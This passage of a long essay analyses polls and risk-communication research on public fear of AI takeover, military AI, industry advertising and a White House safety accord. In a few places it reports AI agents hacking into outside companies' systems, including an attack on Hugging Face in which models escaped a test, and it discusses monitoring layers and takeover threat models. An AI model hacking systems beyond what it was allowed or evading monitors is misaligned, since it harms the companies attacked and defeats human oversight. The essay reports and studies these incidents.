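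Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as good for society were the most likely to support its military use. With other factors held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. A more favourable view of military force had the next strongest association, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a group, but people who held that view were more likely to oppose the system that destroys units by itself.

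People who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more, by 0.10 points for each point on the risk scale, although the researchers had expected them to support it less. The scale covered job losses and voter manipulation, as well as threats to humanity's existence and the loss of control over our lives as AI makes more decisions.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may think AI is dangerous, that hostile countries will use it anyway, and that their own country therefore needs it too. Others may think AI is powerful and so expect both great benefits and great risks. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to pick high numbers whatever the question, which alone would make the answers rise together.

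### Why support doesn't show that people feel calmer

People who like AI support its use in defence, but the survey can't show that talking about defence would help people like AI, because each person answered it once and nobody was given a message. A good opinion of AI could easily lead people to approve of its military uses, rather than the reverse. For example, someone may approve of AI that analyses satellite images because they enjoy using a chatbot, and telling a frightened neighbour about the satellite images wouldn't give the neighbour that experience.

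A third factor, such as general trust in technology or institutions, could also lead people both to approve of military AI and to expect AI to be good for society, even if neither opinion affects the other. Jungherr and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education and several political attitudes, but no survey can measure everything that might matter. They say that their design does not allow causal claims.

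Even proof that hearing about these uses increases support for them would not show that it reduces fear of a takeover, because people can support a use of AI and still be afraid. Similarly, a person can want their country to have a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and also fear that a virus will escape from it. The survey found both attitudes toward AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans' average agreement that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence was 5.59, and their average agreement that we risk losing control over our lives was 5.27. Yet their average support was above the middle of the scale for all six military uses, including the one with no human involved.

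Supporters of military AI saw slightly more risk in AI than non-supporters did. If supporting it made people calmer, we would expect supporters to see less risk, all else being equal, so the encouraging reading is even less plausible.

### Support that depends on a threat

American polls suggest that mentioning foreign rivals can raise support for military AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. In the survey, 39% of respondents said the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48% said it should not. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% were against.

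This large shift doesn't come from reassurance. The second question asked people to imagine a frightening situation, in which a hostile country had autonomous weapons, and more of them then wanted their own side to have them too. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. An official who defends military AI by pointing to China may win support for it but leave people more afraid of AI in general.

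More respondents expected AI to improve the detection of military threats and the analysis of intelligence, which officials would call defensive uses, than to make them worse. But 20% to 32% had no opinion, depending on the use, and respondents were split over whether AI would make national security risks better (37%) or worse (41%).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 71% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons, partly to defend against enemies who might use them. Only 21% wanted to deploy them, and 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

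In early March, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults about similar subjects in a poll commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 72% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life. Groups that commission polls can choose questions that suit their cause, and some of ARI's were leading. One began with the statement that experts warn of unprecedented government surveillance. But the two polls worded the question about human approval differently and both found large majorities, so that result is probably sound.

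In two polls, more people thought AI companies should be able to limit how the military uses their AI than thought the military should decide, but only ITIF's poll found a majority in favor of company limits.

| Poll | Companies may set limits | Military decides |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March 2026 | 44% | 25% |

ITIF's question included domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban, which may explain part of the difference. In the YouGov poll for The Economist, Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. In ARI's poll, 41% thought the government should negotiate limits with a company that refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Another 12% would force the company to allow them, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country,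 and 31% were not sure.

ITIF found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many of these answers were probably first reactions. Its poll also came before Anthropic's final refusal and President Trump's order to stop using the company's products.

These polls show that many people worry about how the government itself would use AI, though they did not measure fear of takeover either. In the poll ARI published, 60% had little or no trust in the federal government not to abuse AI surveillance tools. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI, only 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. A speech about how much the armed forces already do with AI could easily make people with these doubts more worried.

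### Does familiarity help?

Supporters of the proposal might reply that familiarity matters more than any single message, and that people will relax as AI becomes an ordinary part of government. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, tested a version of this idea by surveying 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about four autonomous technologies: vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons.

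People with more knowledge or experience of AI and similar technologies were more likely to support autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not weapons. Opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two surveys, even as AI became more common.

Horowitz and colleagues had expected weapons to be an exception. Most people know about autonomous weapons from films and campaigns but will never operate one, so they have no everyday experience to counter those frightening portrayals. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover either. By this reasoning, familiarity with a chatbot or a tax website would do little to reduce the fear of a takeover.

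The researchers also found that familiarity can make people less accepting of AI. People were less willing to accept it in their own lives than in society at large, especially when it would take over something they already did themselves. An experienced driver may be happy for others to use self-driving cars but want to keep driving. If this also applies to government, people may accept AI that sorts letters in a distant office more readily than AI that decides their own benefit claim.

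Cyber defence is the most promising example for officials, since it is a defensive use and people with more familiarity were more likely to support it. But the surveys measured knowledge and experience built up over years, which is very different from reading a press release. People who already liked technology may also have been more likely to learn about it. The surveys were also done before ChatGPT, when few people could have imagined hundreds of AI agents attacking a company during a test. AI hacking is now one of the public's main worries, so a talk on cyber defence might also remind people of the attacks.

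### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the proposal directly with a survey experiment that measures fear of takeover. They could randomly assign a representative sample to read one of five texts of equal length:

1. A text that has nothing to do with AI or government
2. A true account of a public service that improved without AI
3. A similar account in which AI brought about the improvement
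4. A true account of AI in a defensive use, such as detecting attacks on hospital networks
5. A description of what governments and companies do to keep the most capable AI systems under control

Comparing readers' answers after the two accounts of a public service would show what the AI adds, which the British experiment could not fully separate from the effect of better service. Comparing the defensive example with the unrelated text would show whether the example has any effect. The text about keeping advanced systems under control addresses the fear more directly, so including it would show whether everyday examples are the best use of an official's time.

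The questions would have to mention takeover. Participants could estimate the chance that AI systems, rather than humans, will hold decisive control over society by 2050, and say how much this worries them. Separate questions should cover a sudden seizure of power, a gradual handover, and people misusing AI, because a text might ease one of these fears but not the others. The researchers should also repeat the British questions on trust and control, and ask whether people support safety rules for advanced AI. Otherwise they could not tell whether a reassuring text also makes people care less about precautions.

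The first round of questions should come several weeks before the reading, so that people can't easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Another round two weeks after the reading would show whether the effect lasts. Before that round, half of each group could read about a real failure, such as Robodebt. This would test "failure by success" on the same people over time and show whether reassurance protects people from bad news or makes the disappointment worse.

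The experiment would need to be large, because a short text usually has a small effect. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. The benefits text in the British experiment changed the sense of lost control by a d of 0.25, and about 250 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of that size. To detect an effect of 0.1, which may be more realistic for a fear that the text doesn't mention, each group would need about 1,570 people, or 7,850 in all.

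The proposal would have support if people who read about AI in a public service feared a takeover less than people who read about the same kind of service without AI, and if the difference lasted. If the first group only trusted the government more, such messages would improve the government's reputation without reducing the fear. Current evidence makes the second result more likely, perhaps with a slightly stronger sense of lost control. The British researchers paid each participant 90 pence. At that rate, one round of the larger experiment would cost about £7,000 in payments, far less than a national information campaign.

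## What have officials and companies tried, and did it work?

Officials and companies have tried many ways to improve the public's view of AI without first running an experiment like this. In 2026 they paid for advertising, presented AI as a race against China, signed a safety accord and gave the technology a new official name. Opinion polls show no sign that any of this reduced fear, but they can't show how people would have felt without it.

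The attempt closest to the proposal was America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump presented it on 29 September 2026. He signed the accord and the renaming order the same day, so no national poll can separate the website's effect from theirs.

### Advertising

The best-documented campaign comes from Build American AI, a non-profit whose parent is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The organisers wanted one set of federal rules in place of different state laws, and they promised to publicise what AI could do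 for workers.

Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had received $500,000 from its parent group, Leading the Future, by the end of 2025. Leading the Future had raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

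Some of the adverts asked people to help American AI "beat China" by leaving their contact details. By early March they had cost between $500,000 and $600,000, and the group was calling the more than 500,000 people on its list grassroots supporters. The campaign collected contact details efficiently, at about a dollar a person, but the people who signed up may have liked AI already. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". His own group campaigns against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

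Build American AI also paid social media influencers, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies asked them to warn about China. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of the investigation, reports an offer of $5,000 per TikTok video. In a suggested script, the speaker says she has just learned that China might get her children's data if it overtakes the United States in AI. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the campaign.

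A separate group, the Innovation Council, announced a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI policies, including faster construction of data centres. Its founder, former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, does not plan to name the donors, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

Opinion did not improve while these groups were advertising. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that Americans' general view of AI was stable between its spring and summer surveys. In both, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for new data centres nearby fell from 21% to 14%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% over a year in polling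 by Bentley University and Gallup.

This doesn't prove that the advertising failed. Opinion might have worsened without it, and much of it was meant to influence laws and elections. The groups could measure its effect by running adverts in randomly chosen towns and comparing survey results there with those from other towns. But none of the messages above explains how anyone would control a powerful AI system, so there is little reason to expect them to ease fear of a takeover.

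Two polls three months apart gave nearly opposite results on whether American voters view AI favourably. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 43% of registered voters had a favourable view and 54% an unfavourable one. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that when the polling company HarrisX surveyed 2,011 registered voters in July, 56% had a favourable view and 36% an unfavourable one. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, since Annenberg found no improvement over roughly the same period. The gap more likely comes from differences in the questions and in how the pollsters reached people.

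Even if HarrisX's figure is right, it is weak evidence about fear. In the July edition of the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, which HarrisX helps run, 82% of voters said AI had social dangers and two-thirds wanted the country to slow AI development, according to Stagwell's *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026). Many people evidently like AI but want it developed more slowly.

### The race with China

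The message about China draws on a belief many Americans hold, that American leadership in AI is important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% gave a 6 or higher for the importance of American leadership in AI, and 72% did so for how concerned they would be if China led.

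Support looks weaker in a poll from June 2026. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. But 6 out of 10 is just above the middle of RAND's scale, and many people who chose it might have told Pew "somewhat". Pew's top two groups total 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so most Americans want the country to lead, though fewer than half feel strongly about it.

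Young people, who are the most negative about AI, care least about whether the US leads in it. Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so, by 54% to 34%.

People also rank safety above winning the AI race. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reported. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

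*Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a poll digest from Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a more direct comparison from July 2024. In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. But the question linked the careful approach to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would oppose, so the Quinnipiac result is better evidence.

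A warning about China gives people a reason to accept the dangers of AI, but it doesn't make those dangers seem smaller. It may also give people something new to fear. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is. People in the larger group who believe the winner will dominate the loser have more to worry about after hearing the warning.

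The race is also part of the case for fearing a takeover, because Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to erode human oversight. Officials who say the country must not slow down are describing that pressure. At the signing of the accord, Trump told his guests that there would be a winner and a loser, Financial Express reported. He had hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, but said they hadn't spent much time on AI. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to develop AI with people's well-being in mind.

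### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence responds more directly to the fear than the advertising does. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
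2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

One stated aim of the AI accord released by the White House is to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to passages quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the same point in a post included in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

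The checks address a real weakness. A separate team responsible for following up on alerts might have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a board committee could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a warning.

However, the companies face no legal penalty for breaking these promises. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that the accord sets no enforceable safety thresholds and creates no regulator, though it allows for later laws. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they found.

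That matters because an audit can reassure people only if a dangerous system would probably fail it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's controls are good enough. The company promises that they are. If companies with good controls make this promise 95% of the time and companies with bad controls make it 90% of the time, the listener should now believe that the chance is

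0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The promise has told her almost nothing, because nearly every company would make it. Now suppose an auditor approves 95% of good controls but only 20% of bad ones. After a pass, the chance rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the third layer could raise public confidence more than the signatures. That advantage is lost if a company can choose a lenient auditor, because the 20% then rises towards 95% and a pass provides no more information than a promise.

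Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both signed the accord, called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Elon Musk, who also signed, said that they would be "grading each other's homework", according to Financial Express. That would probably not reassure a sceptic, and it undersells the accord, which calls for an independent auditor. When reporters asked Trump why the public shouldn't worry, he said the industry had people who loved the country and the world, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*.

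Several polls published around the time the accord was signed cannot show a reaction to it. Quinnipiac released one poll, described by NOWnews, on 29 September, but conducted the interviews from 24 to 27 September, before the signing. It published its poll on human survival on 30 September. A national poll normally takes several days, so most or all of those interviews must also have come before the signing.

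The October Reuters/Ipsos poll on loss of control is more useful, because it started on 30 September, the day after the signing. Its result was about the same as in August 2025, so the accord did not visibly reduce fear in its first week. It may still have had a small effect, if fear rose in September and then fell back. Many voters may not have heard of the accord, and no company could have completed all the promised audits in a week. A later poll would be a fairer test if the audits take place and the companies publish the results.

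### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had complained that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The order binds only the executive branch. Acts of Congress keep the old term unless Congress changes them, so officials now use a different term from the laws they administer.

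The new name has spread slowly. U.S. searches for it roughly tripled at one point after the order and then settled down, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. About two months after the order, The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reported that people in all 50 states had searched for the old term more often than the new one over the previous month. Even Republican politicians used the new name in only about one in 12 posts on the subject, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

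The Census Bureau now also uses the name in a survey, asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In responses from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9% of firms said they did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous round. The new wording may have confused some of them, but nobody has established that it caused the rise or exactly when the bureau introduced it.

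The name "superintelligence" is a strange choice for calming people, because Yudkowsky and Soares use it for the AI they think would kill everyone. In a September CNN/SSRS poll, 88% of Americans were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, argued in the Daily Beast report that the label could hurt Trump because it suggests that AI is already smarter than humans.

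His argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The "killer robots" label made little difference in Carpenter and Young's experiment, so people may react less to names than commentators expect. A simple survey experiment could compare the two names for AI.

The order also makes it harder to carry out the proposal to talk about everyday uses. An official who wants to reassure people has to explain that software for sorting permits is very different from the systems they fear, but federal agencies must now use the same alarming name for both. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, made a similar complaint about chatbots and image generators, according to Hindustan Times. He warned that the rebranding blurs the distinction in debates about how to govern the most advanced systems.

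### Warnings and promises from the same people

AI executives have warned of catastrophe and promised abundance, sometimes within days of each other. In September, Musk said he shared Amodei's concerns about losing control of AI. Later that month, at the White House, he said "by far the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance in which everyone had a high income and better medical care than he himself has now.

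Companies have sent similar mixed messages. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus, a document for potential investors, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion but also warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. While Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event on 29 September, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

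The warnings and promises can both be sincere. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can honestly say that abundance is more likely, just as a surgeon may tell a patient that an operation will probably cure him but might kill him. The patient can refuse or ask another surgeon, but the public can't opt out of the risk from a powerful AI system. Telling people that things will probably go well doesn't address who gave the company permission to take that risk.

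Mixed messages are also hard to believe because listeners can find a selfish motive for both the promises and the warnings. The promises help sell AI. The warnings can sound like a sales pitch too, and companies that offer shares to the public have legal reasons to disclose serious risks. People who already distrust the industry can dismiss both, while those who believe the warnings will wonder why the companies keep building AI. Amodei's answer at the White House was "We can win safely if we do this right", but listeners can't easily check whether Anthropic is doing it right.

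Trump's messages also conflict. He has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes, yet he signed an accord meant to stop AI models from hacking into other systems. The four layers of checks are necessary only if people were right to be concerned.

### What persuaded people in focus groups

The most detailed evidence on how people react to these messages comes from dial tests by the research firm Engagious, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show which parts of a message they like. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

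Engagious wanted a message that would build support for safety rules. Its script started with present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed laws. In the first round, the evidence for catastrophic risks was warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who had dismissed future dangers as speculation were now hearing about something that had already happened.

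Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but it performed poorly. Participants did not believe many of its claims that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Executives make similar promises in public.

The tests can't show how much of the second round's success came from the Hugging Face material, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. Participants then mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had made them think of science fiction.

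Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or whether the same people came back for the second round. It also doesn't name a sponsor, which matters because the project was designed to find the best case for regulation, and the optimistic script was the "opposition" script. A company promoting AI might have written a stronger one. The results are therefore best treated as ideas to test in a larger randomised experiment.

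If a specific event persuaded people when famous names did not, that could help the proposal, which also relies on concrete examples. The optimistic script that failed made broad promises about the future, but Engagious did not test a true story about a faster benefit claim or a cyberattack that AI had stopped. The Hugging Face incident contains such a story, because the company's AI-based defences helped it detect and contain the intruders. People might find the full account less frightening than the escape alone, or they might remember only the escape.

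The groups also suggest that officials can both regulate AI and reassure the public. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

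### Trust in companies and officials

Low trust makes it harder for any of these messages to work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot.

Individual executives are unpopular too. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from early May. Net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable opinions) was −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. Asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none of them or were unsure, while Google came first with 10%. Veleonis advises business leaders on public opinion and so benefits from showing them they have a problem, but its results agree with Quinnipiac's.

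| Who | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or no trust in them | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 |
| Businesses | 27% trust them to use AI responsibly | Bentley–Gallup, 2026, in Semafor |
| Congress | 83% distrust it to regulate AI responsibly | Veleonis, May 2026 |
| President Trump | 25% approve of his handling of AI, 58% disapprove | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026, in NOWnews |
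| President Trump | 67% disapprove of his handling of AI | AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times |

The two results for Trump don't show that the accord made him less popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 17% neither approved nor disapproved. If more people chose a side in AP-NORC's poll because of how its questions were asked, its disapproval figure would be higher even if nobody had changed their mind. Enten cites an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 30% approved, slightly more than in Quinnipiac's, and that difference could also come from polling methods.

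People can also disapprove of a president's policy without distrusting what he says. Some disapprove because they want stricter rules, and they might welcome a binding version of the accord. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who uses AI at work, told the AP that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration had responded to the companies' own warnings with a new name and a request that they police themselves.

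The opposition party has little advantage in public trust on AI. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. A message from a politician of either party would therefore reach many people who doubt the speaker, including some of the party's own supporters.

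## What does research on risk communication recommend?

### Lowering fear and informing people

Risk communication researchers advise officials to decide first what a message is for. In *Responding to Community Outrage*, the American consultant Peter Sandman (1993) distinguishes alarming people who take a serious danger too lightly from calming people who are very upset about a small one. He wrote the book for the second task. It assumes that the danger is low, and he warns that practically nothing in it will help officials whose public is too calm. He also says he can't judge which task a particular case calls for, because he is an expert on how people react to chemicals and has no special knowledge of what the chemicals do to them.

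The proposal to calm people about AI takeover also depends on the danger being low, which nobody has established. If the danger is high, the same techniques could do harm. Sandman himself writes that when a hazard is high, officials may want the public to be very upset.

A safer aim is to make people's fear fit the evidence. If a doctor tells a patient that her lump is surely nothing, she feels better whether or not she has cancer, and she may skip the biopsy. If the doctor says instead that most such lumps are harmless and that a biopsy will show whether hers is, she may also feel better, but she will still have the biopsy.

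One way to tell whether a message informs people about a danger or only calms them is to ask whether officials would have said something different if the danger were greater. A list of the ways a tax office uses AI would be the same whether frontier AI was safe or about to escape human control. If the list makes people less afraid of a takeover, they have become calmer without learning anything about that danger. Officials can instead say that experts disagree about the danger, and explain what the government is doing about it and what would make it do more.

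The main argument for reassurance is that too much fear also does harm. In October 1995, British regulators warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

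Fear of AI could similarly lead people to refuse a service that would help them, such as a tool that spots tumours. The Centre for Public Impact warns of such a backlash but doesn't show that one has happened. It cites a poll in which 51% of people opposed using AI to decide guilt in criminal trials, but opposing that use isn't a sign of excessive fear.

The pill scare is a reason to inform people better more than a reason to reassure them, since women needed to know the actual size of the risk. Officials can likewise correct a false belief about a particular AI service without trying to change what people think about AI takeover. Someone can let AI read their medical scan and also want strict controls on the most capable systems.

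### Fischhoff's stages

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that organisations with a risk problem tend to make the same mistakes in the same order. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes eight stages. In each of the first seven, the organisation believes it needs only one more step, and in the eighth it realises that it needs all of them. The examples in the table apply his stages to a benefits agency that uses AI.

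| What the organisation thinks is enough | What a benefits agency might do |
|---|---|
| Getting the numbers right | Test the system and tell nobody |
| Telling people the numbers | Publish an error rate |
| Explaining the numbers | Say what the error rate means for a claimant |
| Showing that people accept similar risks | Point out that caseworkers make mistakes too |
| Showing that it's a good deal | Promise faster payments |
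| Treating people nicely | Train staff to answer questions politely |
| Making people partners | Let claimants help decide how to use the system |

Most of the proposal to talk about everyday AI belongs to the fifth stage, because it tells people what they gain. Fischhoff thinks people need to hear about the benefits, but they also need to hear about the risks. If the risks outweigh the benefits, better wording won't change that.

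He is especially wary of the fourth stage. People accept large risks that bring large benefits and refuse small risks that bring none, so driving cars doesn't oblige them to accept a chemical plant. Sandman and Slovic helped write a guide to such comparisons, which contains repeated warnings in capital letters that using its data this way could severely damage readers' credibility.

Communicators also have to choose which numbers to explain. Fischhoff describes a study in which his colleague Jon Merz modelled patients' decisions about an operation to clear a neck artery. Merz found that only a few of the many possible side effects would make a practical difference to that decision. For a benefit claimant, the most important facts are probably whether the software can stop their payments and how they can get a mistake corrected.

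Fischhoff calls his history "quite speculative", and nobody had systematically documented how organisations learn to talk about risk. His stages are advice from an experienced researcher, and he offers no experiment showing that organisations at later stages get better results. He hopes good communication will lead, at best, to "fewer, but better conflicts", in which people argue about real issues rather than misunderstandings.

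### Hazard and outrage

Sandman divides risk into two parts, hazard and outrage. Hazard is risk as engineers define it, probability times harm. Outrage covers most of the other things people care about, such as whether somebody forced the risk on them, who controls it, whether it is fair, whether those in charge listen, and how much they dread it. He sums this up as "Risk = Hazard + Outrage", a slogan that can't be calculated because the two parts have no common unit.

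Sandman reports a correlation of about 0.2 between how many people a risk kills and how much it upsets people. Squared, that is 0.04, so deaths would account for about 4% of the differences in how upset people are. His book has no footnotes, so readers can't check where the figure comes from.

Sandman argues that people usually overestimate a hazard because they are outraged, rather than the other way round. In his thought experiment, a scientist persuades an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The audience still wants the government to regulate dioxin rather than broccoli. Sandman concludes that correcting people's beliefs about the hazard wouldn't change what they want. But the audience could have a good reason for its choice, since broccoli is nutritious and dioxin has no nutritional value.

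*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman and colleagues, 1993) provides better evidence. It reports three experiments in which New Jersey residents read invented news stories about pollution. The officials were open and helpful in some versions and secretive or dismissive in others.

- **First experiment (86 people).** The officials' behaviour had little effect. Readers of a story about leaking barrels rated the risk 4.18 out of 6 when officials were open and 4.59 when they were not, which could be chance. A story about an incinerator showed no clear effect either.
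- **Second experiment (156 people).** The researchers made the contrast much stronger and added angry residents to one version. The average rating rose from 2.65 to 4.96.
- **Third experiment (595 people).** With a more realistic contrast, in a story about a chemical spill, worse behaviour raised perceived risk by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It didn't significantly change how willing people were to pay $500 to test their water.

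In the third experiment, some people read about a spill roughly 100,000 times worse. They rated it only slightly more serious and were no more worried. Extra technical detail had no effect. Readers of the stories with unhelpful officials also felt they had received less detail, although the amount was the same.

The researchers conclude that outrage has a "significant but not overwhelming" effect. Even this may overstate the role of emotion, because the officials' behaviour also gave readers evidence about the danger. In the second experiment, the helpful official handed out a list of the chemicals, while the other refused to name them. In the third, one agency promised to test the wells and the other refused. A sensible person would worry more about an untested well, whatever the official's manner.

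The 100,000-fold result is a reason to be careful about using these techniques on AI. If people's worry depends more on how officials behave than on the size of the danger, a courteous and open agency could calm people about something that might kill them. Anyone following Sandman's advice therefore also needs a separate, honest assessment of the hazard, and experts can't agree on one for AI takeover.

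### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

In 1993 Paul Slovic argued that people build trust slowly but can lose it in an instant. He and his colleagues had asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, people said bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 points and good news would raise it by 3.07.

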